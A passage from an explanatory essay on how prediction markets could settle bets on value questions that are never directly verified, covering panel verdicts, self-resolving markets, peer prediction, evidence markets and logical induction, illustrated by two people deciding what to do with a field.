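The group can let somebody judge the result afterwards and have the traders forecast that judgement, instead of fixing an index in advance. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* mentions a version of this for smaller decisions and credits it to the law professor Michael Abramowicz. A city might approve a stadium if markets predicted that it would do well in a cost-benefit calculation made after the fact.

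A panel can give the single agreed verdict that turns shouldness into a conditional probability. Suppose a panel of neighbours will visit the field at the end of next year and declare whether things have turned out well. Traders think the probability of a favourable verdict is 0.45 for an orchard, 0.3 for a pond and 0.55 for a meadow. They buy shares in the three outcomes, and all bets are called off if the verdict is unfavourable. If it is favourable, a share pays one dollar if its outcome happened and nothing otherwise, and everyone can see which. On the averaged forecast, the probability of a favourable verdict is 0.41 overall, and the probability of an orchard with a favourable verdict is 0.18. An orchard share should therefore cost 0.18/0.41, or 44 cents, a pond share 29 cents and a meadow share 27 cents. Up to rounding, these are the shouldness figures that the index would give.

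The panel needn't judge every case. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 ways to reward honest answers that nobody can check, and notes that forecasters still do best by being honest when there is only some chance that anyone will check. If Ann and Ben owned ten fields, the neighbours could judge one at random and the traders could forecast all ten. Careful judgement takes a lot of work, and the market would let a few judgements inform many decisions.

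Some evidence suggests that a respected panel can stand in for the truth. Lehmann describes an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people made ten forecasts. Some received a flat payment, some earned more for being close to the actual outcome, and some earned more for being close to the forecasts of a team of "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. The third group was significantly more accurate than the first and not significantly less accurate than the second. It also spent as long on the questions as the second group and consulted as many sources. Its members presumably thought that the best way to predict a superforecaster was to work out the right answer. But to predict a panel's verdict on a meadow, Ann would have to find out what its members like.

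The panel's judgement therefore decides which values count. Graefe and Weinhardt propose settling long-term forecasts by the prices in a second market open only to experts. In *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) raise the related objection that the organiser has to know who the experts are, and that a group that knew this would have less need for a market. It isn't even clear what would count as expertise on questions of value.

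If the panel is the group itself, the market reproduces any flaws in the group's voting. For example, if traders bet on the majority votes of Ann, Ben and Cara, which formed a cycle, shares in all three results would trade close to a dollar, and all three would pay out. Nobody could make a riskless profit from the cycle, because the prices would be accurate forecasts of the votes, even though no ranking is consistent with all three.

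The delay before the vote also matters, because Ben's preferences may change. After ten years with an orchard, he may have grown fond of it, and traders who foresee this will favour the orchard even though he objects to it today. Whether this corrects Ben's mistake or overrides his wishes depends on whether his present or future preferences should decide, and the group settles that when it picks the date of the vote.

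### The market's own closing price

The simplest way to settle the bet is to stop trading at some moment and have every share pay its own closing price, which requires no index or panel. Abramowicz seems to have had something like this in mind in his book *Predictocracy*. Peter McCluskey, who writes about prediction markets, objected in 2008 that a manipulator could set the price.

Suppose orchard shares in the shouldness market cost 44 cents and Ann buys until they cost 70. If an outcome were going to settle the market, anyone who thought 70 was too high could sell to her and wait for it. No outcome will settle this one, so a seller profits only if the price falls before the close. If traders expect Ann to keep buying, they expect the price to stay up, so selling is a losing bet even for people who are sure that 70 is absurd. Any price can last as long as everyone expects it to. Ann also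 has a reason to spend money that an ordinary speculator lacks, since a high price might get her the orchard.

John Maynard Keynes made a similar point about the stock market. He thought investors spent their effort on "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams take the worry seriously but point out that stock prices usually do respond to news about companies, because investors expect one another to respond to it. (Stocks also pay dividends, which anchor their prices in a way that a self-resolving market lacks.) They suggest something similar could happen in a self-resolving market. To guess what others will bet, traders need a common reference point, and the only thing they can all see is the question, so a convention of answering it at face value might arise. They call this the face value hypothesis.

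They tested it in 2017 with four students in Canterbury and two professionals in Melbourne. In each of ten rounds they split the six at random into two markets of three and asked the traders in both for the probability of drawing a black ball from an urn. Every minute the traders learned the colour of another ball drawn at random, five in all. One market paid according to the true proportion of black balls and the other according to its own closing price. Trading stopped at a random moment one to two minutes after the last ball, so nobody could be sure of making the final trade. Each person started with £10 and could gain or lose money.

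| | Settled by the urn | Settled by closing price |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility (standard deviation of the price) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Average squared error of the closing price | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| The same without round nine | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Closing price in round nine (28% black balls) | 72% | 24% |

The closing prices in the two markets differed by about 14 percentage points on average. The self-resolving markets were more accurate overall, but nearly all of that advantage came from round nine, when the ordinary market was very inaccurate.

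A test with six people and twenty markets can show that such a market can work, but not how often it will. Afterwards, two of the six couldn't clearly explain the difference between the payment rules. The instructions also described the closing price as the market's judgement of the probability, which may have nudged people towards the face value reading. Nobody tried to manipulate the prices, but Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams warn that the slightest sign of manipulation might destroy the convention.

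The urn is also an easy case because it contains a definite proportion of black balls and nobody cares what it is. Traders who take the question at face value are all estimating the same number. If Ann and Ben take "How good would a meadow be?" at face value, Ann will get a low number and Ben a high one. Neither has made a mistake, so the convention doesn't determine which number to bet on.

### Letting the last trader settle it

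Srinivasan, Karger and Chen designed a self-resolving market with better incentives in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023, revised 2025). The market is for questions that have a true answer nobody can check, such as what would have happened under a different policy.

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, adds some private information and reports a probability.
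2. After every report, the market closes with a small probability $\alpha$. Nobody knows in advance who will be last.
3. The last $k$ traders receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else's payment depends on the very last report.

If the last trader reports $r$, a trader who moved the forecast from $q'$ to $q$ receives

$$r\ln\frac{q}{q'} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q'}.$$

If Ann moves the forecast that the ground drains from 0.5 to 0.7, she earns 0.167 if the last report is 0.8 and loses 0.172 if it is 0.4. Under this formula, traders do best on average by reporting what they expect the last report to be. The organiser can also run the scheme as trade in shares that each pay the last trader's probability. A drainage share would then pay 80 cents if the last report is 0.8 and 40 cents if it is 0.4.

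The last trader has seen every earlier report, so the last report can be used to settle the bet in place of the truth. If Ann reports honestly and later traders believe her, her honest report is also her best forecast of the final probability, because she can't predict which way later evidence will move it.

This fails if the last trader comes too soon after Ann. The paper gives an example in which the forecast starts at 0.5 and the first trader's information will put it at either 0.49 or 0.99. The second trader knows almost nothing. If the first trader's true probability is 0.49, reporting it earns almost nothing because the forecast barely moves. Falsely reporting 0.99 earns the first trader about 0.64, because the second trader believes the report and also reports about 0.99.

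Hence the flat fee for the last $k$ traders, which guarantees that at least $k$ people with information of their own come between a liar and the payment. The paper proves that the gap between a trader's own probability and the last report that trader expects is at most

$$\frac14\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}-\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)(1-\delta)^k,$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest chance of any piece of private information arising and $\delta$ measures how informative each trader is. If everyone's private information points to the right answer 70% of the time, the formula guarantees a gap below one percentage point once 45 traders come afterwards. Fewer might do in practice, but the design is for crowds and not for two people with a field. To have about 55 traders whose payments depend on the last report, the organiser would set $\alpha$ at 1 in 100, so that the market lasts for 100 reports on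 average.

The main theorem states that, with $k$ large enough, honest reporting is a strict equilibrium. A trader who expects everyone else to be honest, and to believe earlier reports, earns strictly less on average by lying. It rests on five assumptions:

- The traders are rational and indifferent to risk, and everybody knows this.
- They share a common prior, meaning that they would all have the same probabilities if they had the same information.
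- Different pieces of private information lead to different probabilities, so later traders can work out from a report what its author knew.
- Once the true answer is given, one trader's information says nothing further about another's.
- Nobody's information is nearly worthless or nearly conclusive.

Ordinary prediction markets need most of these for similar guarantees, and only the last is unusual.

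Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. Traders can also all report the same number regardless of what they know, but then only the first can earn anything, because nobody else improves on the previous report. A variant that pays each trader by the report a fixed number of places later has a worse equilibrium, in which traders alternate between 0 and 1 and everyone's payment is infinite. The paper favors paying traders by a single final report partly because of problems like this.

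McCluskey considers the scheme an important improvement. He reasons that if 5 of 100 traders are manipulators, there is only a 5% chance that one of them comes last and distorts the payments. That may be too optimistic, because the theorem assumes that later traders take earlier reports as honest, so even an honest last trader would pass on part of an earlier manipulator's distortion. McCluskey also thinks such markets are useful only where later traders will know more than earlier ones. He expects them to be pointless for questions like how many angels can stand on the head of a pin.

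### When traders want different things

Suppose a hundred villagers use this scheme to trade on the claim "A meadow would be the best use of the field." Sixty love meadows and would honestly report 0.9, while the other forty love orchards and would honestly report 0.1. They all know these figures, and nobody's taste gives anyone else a reason to change their mind.

If everyone is honest, the last report will be 0.9 with probability 0.6 and 0.1 with probability 0.4, which averages 0.58. Every villager therefore earns most by reporting 0.58. An orchard lover who reports 0.1 instead earns 0.70 less on average, and a meadow lover who reports 0.9 earns 0.35 less, so honesty isn't an equilibrium. Adding more traders doesn't help, because Ann still wants an orchard after learning that fifty people like meadows. If the question were about drainage, fifty reports from other people would move her towards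 their answer, and she could expect later traders to end up near hers.

The common prior assumption fails. The theorem requires one claim that means the same thing to all the villagers and that they would agree on if they pooled their information. Ann and Ben could know everything about the field and each other and still disagree about the meadow.

The villagers can satisfy the assumption by changing the question. Suppose they think it equally likely that 60% or 40% of them love meadows, and they trade on the claim "Most of us prefer a meadow." Now Ann's love of orchards is evidence against the claim, and her honest probability is 0.4. Ben's is 0.6. Tastes are independent given the true proportion, and all five assumptions hold.

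The market then works, but it combines beliefs about what people want. After a hundred honest reports from sixty meadow lovers and forty orchard lovers, the odds are $1.5^{20}$ to 1 and the price is 99.97%, so the villagers are almost certain which side is larger. The price would be the same if the orchard lovers cared ten times as much as the meadow lovers, because whoever wrote the question decided to count people regardless of how strongly they feel. A single person's taste is also weak evidence, so by the formula above, guaranteeing a gap below one percentage point would take 149 later traders, more than the village has.

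All schemes of this type also assume that traders care only about their payments. Lehmann distinguishes this case from one in which an adviser also wants to influence the decision, which calls for different methods. If the price determines what happens to the field, every villager is in the adviser's position.

### Betting on how others will answer

In a simpler method, people say directly what they think and bet on everyone else's answers. Peker's *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* considers yes-or-no questions whose answers nobody can check. Participants buy or sell one unit of an asset that pays the fraction of people who endorse "yes". The organiser sets the price at the fraction everyone would have expected beforehand. A later paper by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (2025), presents the choice as a bet that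 the fraction will be higher or lower than expected.

When the question is "Do you prefer a meadow?" and the villagers are still unsure whether 60% or 40% of them do, the price is 50 cents. A meadow lover thinks 60% has a probability of 0.6, and so expects 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40%, or 52%, to answer "yes". An orchard lover expects 48%. Meadow lovers therefore buy and orchard lovers sell, which reveals their tastes. The organiser never has to find out whether a meadow really is better.

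This settlement comes closest so far to eliciting values themselves, because people's own preferences determine which bet looks profitable to them. But it works only as long as people's tastes affect their forecasts of other people's tastes. If everyone knew that exactly 60% loved meadows, the price would be 60 cents and nobody would gain by buying or selling. The result also shows only how many people love meadows. The group could learn more by asking a series of questions such as "Do you prefer a meadow to a coin toss between an orchard and a pond?", which would gradually determine each person's utilities. It would then have the original table, filled in with honest reports, but still no way to compare Ann's utilities with Ben's.

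Lehmann reports two experiments on the method. In the first, participants guessed which of two boxes the experimenter had chosen, and could do an unpaid chore to see a marble from it. People who won money for picking the right box did the most chores, those who bet on others' answers did fewer, and those paid a flat amount did the fewest. In the second, betting on others' answers raised the number of people who admitted to breaking infection-control rules by 10%, but it also left participants less confident that they understood what was going on. A separate study of a very similar market found no effect on honesty.

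Other methods that pay people for matching their peers have done worse. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, ran the first controlled online experiment on one of them. Players soon coordinated on false reports that paid better than the truth, while most people who received a fixed payment were honest. Lying was easy to learn because people played the game many times and could see all the possible payments. Telling the truth also took no effort, so there was none for a reward to encourage.

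The best-tested approach to questions of value, the Bayesian truth serum, is cruder. Invented by Drazen Prelec, it asks people for their own answer and a forecast of everyone else's, and scores the two together. The scoring is hard to follow, so experimenters usually just tell participants that honesty will earn them the most. In one study that Lehmann reviews, people donated 44% of their earnings when the donation was real and said they would donate 77% when it was hypothetical. A third group, asked the hypothetical question but told that honesty paid, said 47%. In a vote on funding a public good, 40% voted yes when the money was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. The same announcement lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%. Lehmann calls this approach "the intimidation method" and notes that the announcement may be false, since honesty pays best only if other people are honest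 too.

### Settling from evidence

In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) propose settling bets with evidence that the traders themselves submit. In their main example, traders bet on which language model is better at some task. They buy shares in the models and also submit test questions with answers. Once the market has collected a set number of questions, $K$, each model's score is the fraction it answered correctly. A lottery that favours higher scores then decides which model's shares pay. Model $i$ wins with probability proportional to $e^{\theta_i/\tau}$, where $\theta_i$ is its score and the organiser chooses $\tau$.

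The lottery discourages traders from withholding inconvenient evidence. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader with $n$ pieces of evidence who withholds some of them can change the winning chances by at most $n/(\tau K)$ in total. Suppose $K$ is 100, a trader has five pieces, and three alternatives score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. If $\tau$ is 1, the trader can shift the chances by at most 0.05, but the chances are nearly equal, at 39%, 32% and 29%. If $\tau$ is 0.1, the best alternative wins 84% of the time, but the limit on the trader's influence rises to 0.5. The organiser therefore has to balance a decisive result against honest evidence. This tradeoff matters less because the group can ignore the lottery and look at which alternative has the most support.

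Traders also earn money for supplying evidence. Good evidence reduces the amount the organiser has at stake, and the trader who supplied it receives part of that reduction. The reward is largest when the prices are most uncertain. A cautious person can submit evidence without taking a position and without risking a loss.

In the paper's design, a language model screens out false, irrelevant and duplicate submissions, and gives reasons for each decision. Traders can't do this for one another, since they would approve whatever helped the shares they hold. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can challenge it by staking money and writing a counter-argument, and the model then decides again. A successful challenger gets the stake back with a small reward, and an unsuccessful one loses it. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is a single point of failure, though they expect better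 models to make fewer errors. So far only proofs support the design, and they assume that collecting evidence takes no money or effort.

For the field, traders might submit soil surveys, fruit prices and counts of butterflies. A judge could check most of these facts, but settling the bet also requires a yes or no on whether each item supports an orchard, a pond or a meadow. When the question is which language model is better, the correct answer to the test question determines that yes or no. Ben would say that a report that meadows attract bees supports a meadow, but Ann, who dislikes being stung, would say it doesn't. The scoring also gives every item equal weight, so twenty small points about wildflowers would outweigh the news that an orchard would pay off Ann's debts.

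Ann and Ben could give the judge written instructions on which considerations count in favour of which options, and how much. Traders would then have reason to look for facts that neither owner had thought of, and a few of those facts might change what Ann or Ben wants. But the instructions would have to specify how many bee stings an orchard is worth, and Ann and Ben would need to agree on that number before anyone could trade.

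## Does logical induction show how to price claims that are never settled?

Ann and Ben have no judge that both accept, so every way of settling a shouldness share has required them to agree on something first. The reply to Ngo suggested that a market might work without a judge, and cited logical induction as a precedent because some of its shares have sensible prices even though they never pay out. Logical induction shows how to keep the prices of such shares consistent, but many different sets of prices are consistent, and the set a market reaches depends partly on how much money each trader starts with.

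### How the algorithm works

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Every statement implies every theorem, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be certain of every other theorem. Real people are unsure of theorems they haven't had time to work out, such as one that gives a very distant digit of pi. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) handles this uncertainty with a simulated betting market. The market's prices serve as probabilities and change from day to day as the computation continues.

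1. Every statement in a formal language has a share, worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.
2. A deductive process publishes a finite list of proved statements each day, and the list only ever grows. On day $n$ it might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most $n$ characters.
3. The traders are computer programs. Each day a trader submits an order that specifies how many shares of each statement to buy or sell at any given prices. It must compute the order efficiently, in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$, and a tiny change in prices may change the order only slightly.
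4. To value a trader's holdings, the algorithm considers every "world" that is still open. A world labels each statement true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the list so far.

A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, over all days and all open worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share a day. The trader would risk only what it spent before the proof appeared, and after that it would gain 50 cents a day without limit. A market that no efficient trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

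To build one, the algorithm lists all the efficient traders and gives them budgets. A trader with a budget of $b$ dollars has its orders scaled down whenever they could take its losses past $b$ in some open world. The algorithm runs a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget, and multiplies the orders of trader number $k$ with budget $b$ by $2^{-k-b}$. These factors work like starting wealth, which halves from each trader to the next. The most that all the traders together can lose is

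$$\sum_{k}\sum_{b} b\,2^{-k-b} = 2 \text{ dollars}.$$

The algorithm then adds all the orders together and looks for prices at which the combined order can't make money in any world. Suitable prices can be described using a rule that raises a price whenever the traders as a whole want to buy at it and lowers it whenever they want to sell, keeping it between $0 and $1. Since the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the traders as a whole buy only shares that cost $1 and sell only shares that cost nothing, and neither trade can be profitable. A computer can get close enough to such prices to keep the combined profit on day $n$ to at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, which adds up to no more than $1 over all time. Since the combined profit is limited and the other traders can lose only $2 between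 them, no single trader can make unlimited profit.

The fixed point also deals with one kind of circularity. Take a statement that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at or above it, no price would balance their orders. But their orders must change continuously with the price, so they shrink as it approaches 50 cents and a balance exists. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of a sequence of such statements converge to 50 cents. The fixed point helps less with a shouldness share that pays its own closing price, because any price is already stable and the theorem guarantees that at least one fixed point exists without giving a way to choose among many.

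The market learns to price statements that will eventually be proved before the deductive process proves them. If a program can quickly list a sequence of hard-to-prove theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches $1 as $n$ grows, even if its proof won't appear for millions of days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones. The price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents for distant digits of pi that no efficient method can predict, until somebody computes the digit.

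### Shares that never pay

Suppose neither $P$ nor $Q$ can be proved or refuted. A trader buys ten shares of $P$ at 20 cents and ten shares of $Q$ at 30 cents, for a total of $5.

| | Both true | Only P true | Only Q true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares | $20 | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Profit | $15 | $5 | $5 | −$5 |

Then a proof of "$P$ or $Q$" appears on the list. It eliminates the last column, so the trader is at least $5 ahead in every remaining world. Although neither share has paid or ever will, the trader can now risk more, because the algorithm sets its spending limit by its worst remaining world. With a budget of $6, the trader could risk only $1 more before the proof and can risk $11 after it.

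If the prices stayed at 20 and 30 cents, the trader could repeat the purchase every day and exploit the market. The two prices must therefore sum to at least a dollar in the limit, and to exactly a dollar if the list also comes to include "not both $P$ and $Q$". This argument doesn't determine how the dollar is divided between them.

The accounting by worlds is essential because prices in a market that paid out only on proofs would reflect only whether statements have proofs. If neither a statement nor its negation could be proved, both would be worth nothing. In a logical inductor, their prices sum to a dollar in the limit because exactly one of them is true in each world.

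### What the theorems guarantee for unprovable statements

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every price converges, including the price of a statement that can never be proved or disproved. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy a share each time the price was low and sell it each time the price was high, making at least 20 cents per swing. The profit comes from resale, so the trader doesn't need the statement to be settled. Together, the limiting prices form a probability distribution over all worlds consistent with the axioms.

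The limiting price of an independent statement, one that the axioms neither prove nor refute, can't be zero or a dollar. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price first falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than $1 in total. If the price approached zero, the trader would accumulate an unlimited number of shares, each worth a dollar in some world that is never ruled out. That would exploit the market, so the limiting price must be above zero. Similarly, a trader who sells shares as the price rises keeps the limit below a dollar.

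How low the price can go depends on how simple the statement is. There is a positive constant $C$ such that every statement $\phi$ that the axioms don't refute has a limiting price of at least

$$C \cdot 2^{-\kappa(\phi)},$$

where $\kappa(\phi)$ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $\phi$. A statement that takes ten more bits to specify has a floor about a thousand times lower. There is a matching ceiling below a dollar. These are only bounds, and they leave most of the range open.

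The consistency of Peano arithmetic is a good test case, because Kurt Gödel proved that the axioms can't establish it if they are consistent. Over time, a logical inductor becomes almost certain that no proof of a contradiction exists below a given length, even if that length grows as fast as any computable function. Yet the price of the claim that no such proof exists at any length stays strictly between zero and a dollar.

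All these guarantees concern the long run, but Ann and Ben have to decide about the digging this year. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still be a logical inductor, because the definition ignores any finite number of bad days. No computable formula can give, for each theorem, a date by which its price will be close to a dollar. If one could, a computer could decide whether any given statement was provable by checking its price on that date, which is known to be impossible.

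### Replacing settlement with a game

Garrabrant's market relies on a list of proofs from one chosen set of axioms. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that this doesn't explain why anyone should trust those axioms. They want the answer to be that traders who use the axioms make a lot of money. They also want a method that works for claims about the physical world.

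Some claims that have no fixed settlement date are still easy to bet on. A share in "Bob will die" can pay a dollar when he dies. A share in "Bob is immortal" can pay a dollar immediately, on condition that the holder returns it if Bob dies. Claims that combine "some" and "every" are harder, such as "some number $x$ is at least as large as every number $y$". This is false, but it looks true if we check only the numbers up to 100, because 100 is at least as large as all of them. The same happens at any other limit, so a share that paid according to the numbers checked so far would always be worth a dollar.

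Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no cleverer payment rule solves the problem in general. Let $v(t)$ be what a share is worth on day $t$, as calculated by some computer program. For the share to track the truth, $v(t)$ must approach 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. "Approaches 1" means that for every margin there is some day such that on every later day $v(t)$ lies within that margin of 1. This has three alternating layers of "every" and "some". If the rule worked for all claims, each of them would be equivalent to a claim with three layers. But some claims with four layers have no three-layer equivalent, so the rule must fail for at least one of them. The same argument excludes any computable rule for scoring forecasts. (An older theorem, the limit lemma of computability theory, implies that two layers are already enough to defeat every such rule.)

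Their alternative is a game between a Verifier and a Falsifier, adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. Take the claim "Some depth of ditch keeps the field dry every spring." The Verifier names a depth, or a finite list of depths, and the Falsifier names some springs. Both wait to see whether the field is dry in those springs, and the winner receives a dollar. Nobody can inspect every spring, but each move makes the claim more specific until it can be checked by observation. A share in the claim is the right to play the Verifier's side, and its price is what traders will pay for that right.

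The prices in this market also converge, and no trader can exploit them. A claim's price converges to a dollar if the Verifier has a computable strategy that beats every computable opponent, and to zero if the Falsifier has one. But a true claim may have no computable winning strategy, and for such claims the paper shows only that the price converges, not what value it converges to. In practice, a large difference in how much computing the two sides' strategies need could also distort the price, so the paper suggests selling strategies in a separate market.

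The game still ends with an observation. "A meadow is better than an orchard" has no layers to strip away, and if Ann and Ben broke it down into smaller claims, they would need to agree which observations counted for the meadow. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh leave claims that people call subjective as an open problem but sketch an approach. Nobody will ever directly observe whether Bob committed a past crime, but the claim is useful because it is connected to things people can observe, such as whether office supplies go missing after someone hires him. A market might select the unobservable claims worth having and then arbitrate bets on them. They think a complete system of this kind would do much the same job as an intelligent agent.

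Ann and Ben connect "the meadow would be good" with different observations. Ben would expect to see himself out among the wildflowers every evening, and Ann would expect to see herself indoors. A claim that summarised both sets of observations would be a good forecast of their moods, but it wouldn't show how to weigh one person's mood against the other's.

### Judges with money

In 2025 Demski proposed treating the judge of a betting market as an additional trader who has unlimited money. If a claim turns out true, the judge offers a dollar for every share, and if it turns out false, the judge sells as many shares as anyone wants for nothing. To the other traders this is the same as settlement, since someone who bought a share at 30 cents ends up with either a dollar or a worthless share. The deductive process in logical induction can serve as the judge.

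A judge who is treated as a trader can have weaker influence in two ways. The judge could aim for a price between zero and a dollar, for instance by buying whenever a claim falls below 5 cents. Or the judge could have limited money, so other traders can eventually push the price past the target. Demski's example of a weaker judge is a trader who buys statements in proportion to their simplicity. This trader profits if a simple statement is later proved, and keeps supporting the price if the statement is undecidable.

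Demski calls traders "collectors" if they buy things for what they see as intrinsic value, and "investors" if they buy to resell. Investors forecast what collectors will eventually pay, so without collectors they would have nothing to forecast. The deductive process is a pure collector, and most traders fall between the two. Demski doesn't expect to find an objective test to tell them apart, because people call a trader a judge when they already trust that trader's verdicts. He applies the same idea to philosophical intuitions. People can use an intuition as evidence against a theory, but they can also give up the intuition if the theory is strong enough, so they can use either to judge the other.

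This describes a market on values better than the usual picture of traders waiting for an outcome. Ann and Ben would be the collectors. Ben would buy "the meadow is best" because he believes it, Ann would sell it because she doesn't, and investors would try to predict which of their convictions would survive further thought.

But a judge with unlimited money must never change its mind. If a judge supported a price of 80 cents on Mondays and 30 cents on Tuesdays, anyone could buy on Tuesday, sell the next Monday and take 50 cents a share from the judge every week. The deductive process avoids this problem because its list only grows. Two judges with unlimited money who disagree create the same problem. If Ann sold without limit at 20 cents and Ben bought without limit at 90, a third person could buy from her and sell to him indefinitely. So at most one judge can have unlimited money, and that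 judge would be a dictator. If no judge does, someone must decide how much money each one gets.

### Claims that end between zero and a dollar

Logical induction assumes that every claim is true or false, because each world labels it one or the other. That assumption makes the prices of a claim $S$ and its negation sum to a dollar, so those prices can't be used to argue for the assumption. The researcher Sam Eisenstat has worked out a version based on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false. In his version, the two prices needn't sum to a dollar unless traders take "$S$ or not $S$" as given.

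Demski went further and asked what logic a market would produce if nobody imposed one. In his market, people trade any goods priced between zero and one dollar. No event has to settle them, since a rich enough trader could fix a price from inside the market. One good implies another if the holder of the first could always swap it for the second without risk of loss. For example, "rain and morning cloud" implies "rain". A market maker issues any contract it can cover without risk, and these contracts behave like logical operations. To bet against $G$, a trader must set aside a dollar per share, so the position is worth a dollar minus the price of $G$, which corresponds to "not $G$". "And" and "or" each come in two versions.

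| Contract | What it is worth | Value if G is 60 cents and H is 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Not G | A dollar minus G | 40 cents |
| G or H, first version | The larger of the two | 70 cents |
| G and H, first version | The smaller of the two | 60 cents |
| G or H, second version | The sum, up to a dollar | $1 |
| G and H, second version | The sum minus a dollar, or nothing if that is negative | 30 cents |

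If every price ended at zero or a dollar, both versions would agree with ordinary logic. When prices can stop in between, each version breaks a rule of ordinary logic. In the first, "$G$ or not $G$" is worth 60 cents, although in ordinary logic it is certain. In the second, it is worth a dollar, but so is "$G$ or $G$", even though $G$ alone is worth 60 cents. This closely resembles a logic that Jan Łukasiewicz devised for statements with more than two truth values. Demski sees it as a logic for vague ideas that nobody has yet made precise.

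Many judgements of value seem to be like this. If the price of "the meadow is good" converges to 60 cents, that could represent the degree to which the group considers the meadow good, rather than a 60% chance of some hidden fact. This reading fits Broome's view that goodness comes in degrees. But the problem of the sailing trip then returns, because no contract can be worth more than a dollar. If saving one friend is worth 60 cents, saving two should be worth $1.20. The group would have to choose a scale on which even the best combination of goods was priced at no more than a dollar.

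Allowing a price to stop at 60 cents also doesn't explain why it stopped there rather than at 40. With no outside judge, where the price stops depends on what people want to buy and how much money they have.

### What carries over to values

The pressure towards consistency carries over almost unchanged. Ann, Ben and Cara's majority votes formed a cycle of three claims: orchard over meadow, meadow over pond, and pond over orchard. Suppose the list of accepted statements includes the rules of a strict ranking, and each claim costs 80 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $2.40. At most two of the claims are true in any ranking, so the trader owes at most $2 and is at least 40 cents ahead, even if nobody ever settles a comparison. The three prices must therefore fall until they sum to at most $2. They must also sum to at least $1, since every ranking makes at least one claim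 true.

Such a market can also account for people revising their views on reflection. Suppose Ann and Ben have both accepted that no use of the field should flood Dora's cellar. If a surveyor then proves that a pond would flood it, the price of "a pond is acceptable" must fall to zero, and traders who suspected this earlier will already have pushed it down. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's current price comes to match its expected future price. If traders can foresee that Ann and Ben will change their minds after more thought, the price changes now. The market could therefore considerably reduce disagreements that come from confusion or unnoticed consequences.

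The list of proofs is much harder to replace. Mathematicians agree on whether a proof follows from the axioms even when they disagree about almost everything else, so traders who misjudge provable statements reliably lose money. The rules of ranking are a poor substitute because they allow every ranking, including Ann's and Ben's.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, defines a deductive process as any computable sequence of growing finite lists of sentences, so the sentences don't have to be proved. By the main theorem, a logical inductor exists for every such process. Ann and Ben could agree on a procedure for adding value claims that they both accept after discussion. Traders would then learn to predict which claims Ann and Ben would add next and what followed from them. But Ann and Ben could never withdraw a claim, which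 is a lot to ask of people who are still making up their minds. And the list would never include the claims they disagree on, which are the ones they wanted the market for.

They could add a contested claim as an axiom anyway. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a new axiom produces a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. The new axiom could be "fruit matters more than flowers" or "flowers matter more than fruit", as long as it is consistent with the rest of the list. Ann and Ben could therefore each get a market that favoured them, and both markets would have the same guarantees.

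### Whether starting wealth matters

If limiting prices didn't depend on how much money each trader started with, the market would weigh Ann against Ben without anyone having to choose the weights. Limiting prices don't depend on starting money when a statement can be proved or refuted. In every logical inductor, the price of a provable statement converges to a dollar and the price of a refutable one to zero, and traders who bet the wrong way lose their money.

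Independent statements are different. Suppose we take the standard algorithm and give one trader, a supporter of some independent claim, an extra $30. The supporter buys shares in that claim whenever they cost less than 90 cents, and buys more the cheaper they are. Some world in which the claim is true always stays open, and we can add up everyone's profits there:

1. All the traders together, the supporter included, make at most $1.
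2. The other traders together lose at most $2, so the supporter gains at most $3.
3. The supporter gains at least 10 cents on every share, so the supporter never buys more than 30 shares, for less than $27 in all.

The supporter's money therefore never runs out. Since the purchases have a finite total, they must shrink toward zero, which can happen only if the price approaches a limit of 90 cents or more. If the $30 goes instead to an opponent who sells whenever the price is above 10 cents, the same argument shows that the limit is 10 cents or less. Both markets are logical inductors with the same axioms and the same set of trading programs, and they differ only in who started with the $30.

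More generally, *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* shows that the prices of any logical inductor are also the prices of a market that contains every efficient trader and one extra trader, who takes the other side of everybody else's combined orders. The others can't make unlimited profits, so the extra trader's losses are limited and a finite budget is enough to cover them. Only the budgets and the extra trader are left to choose, but this still allows a great deal of freedom in pricing independent statements.

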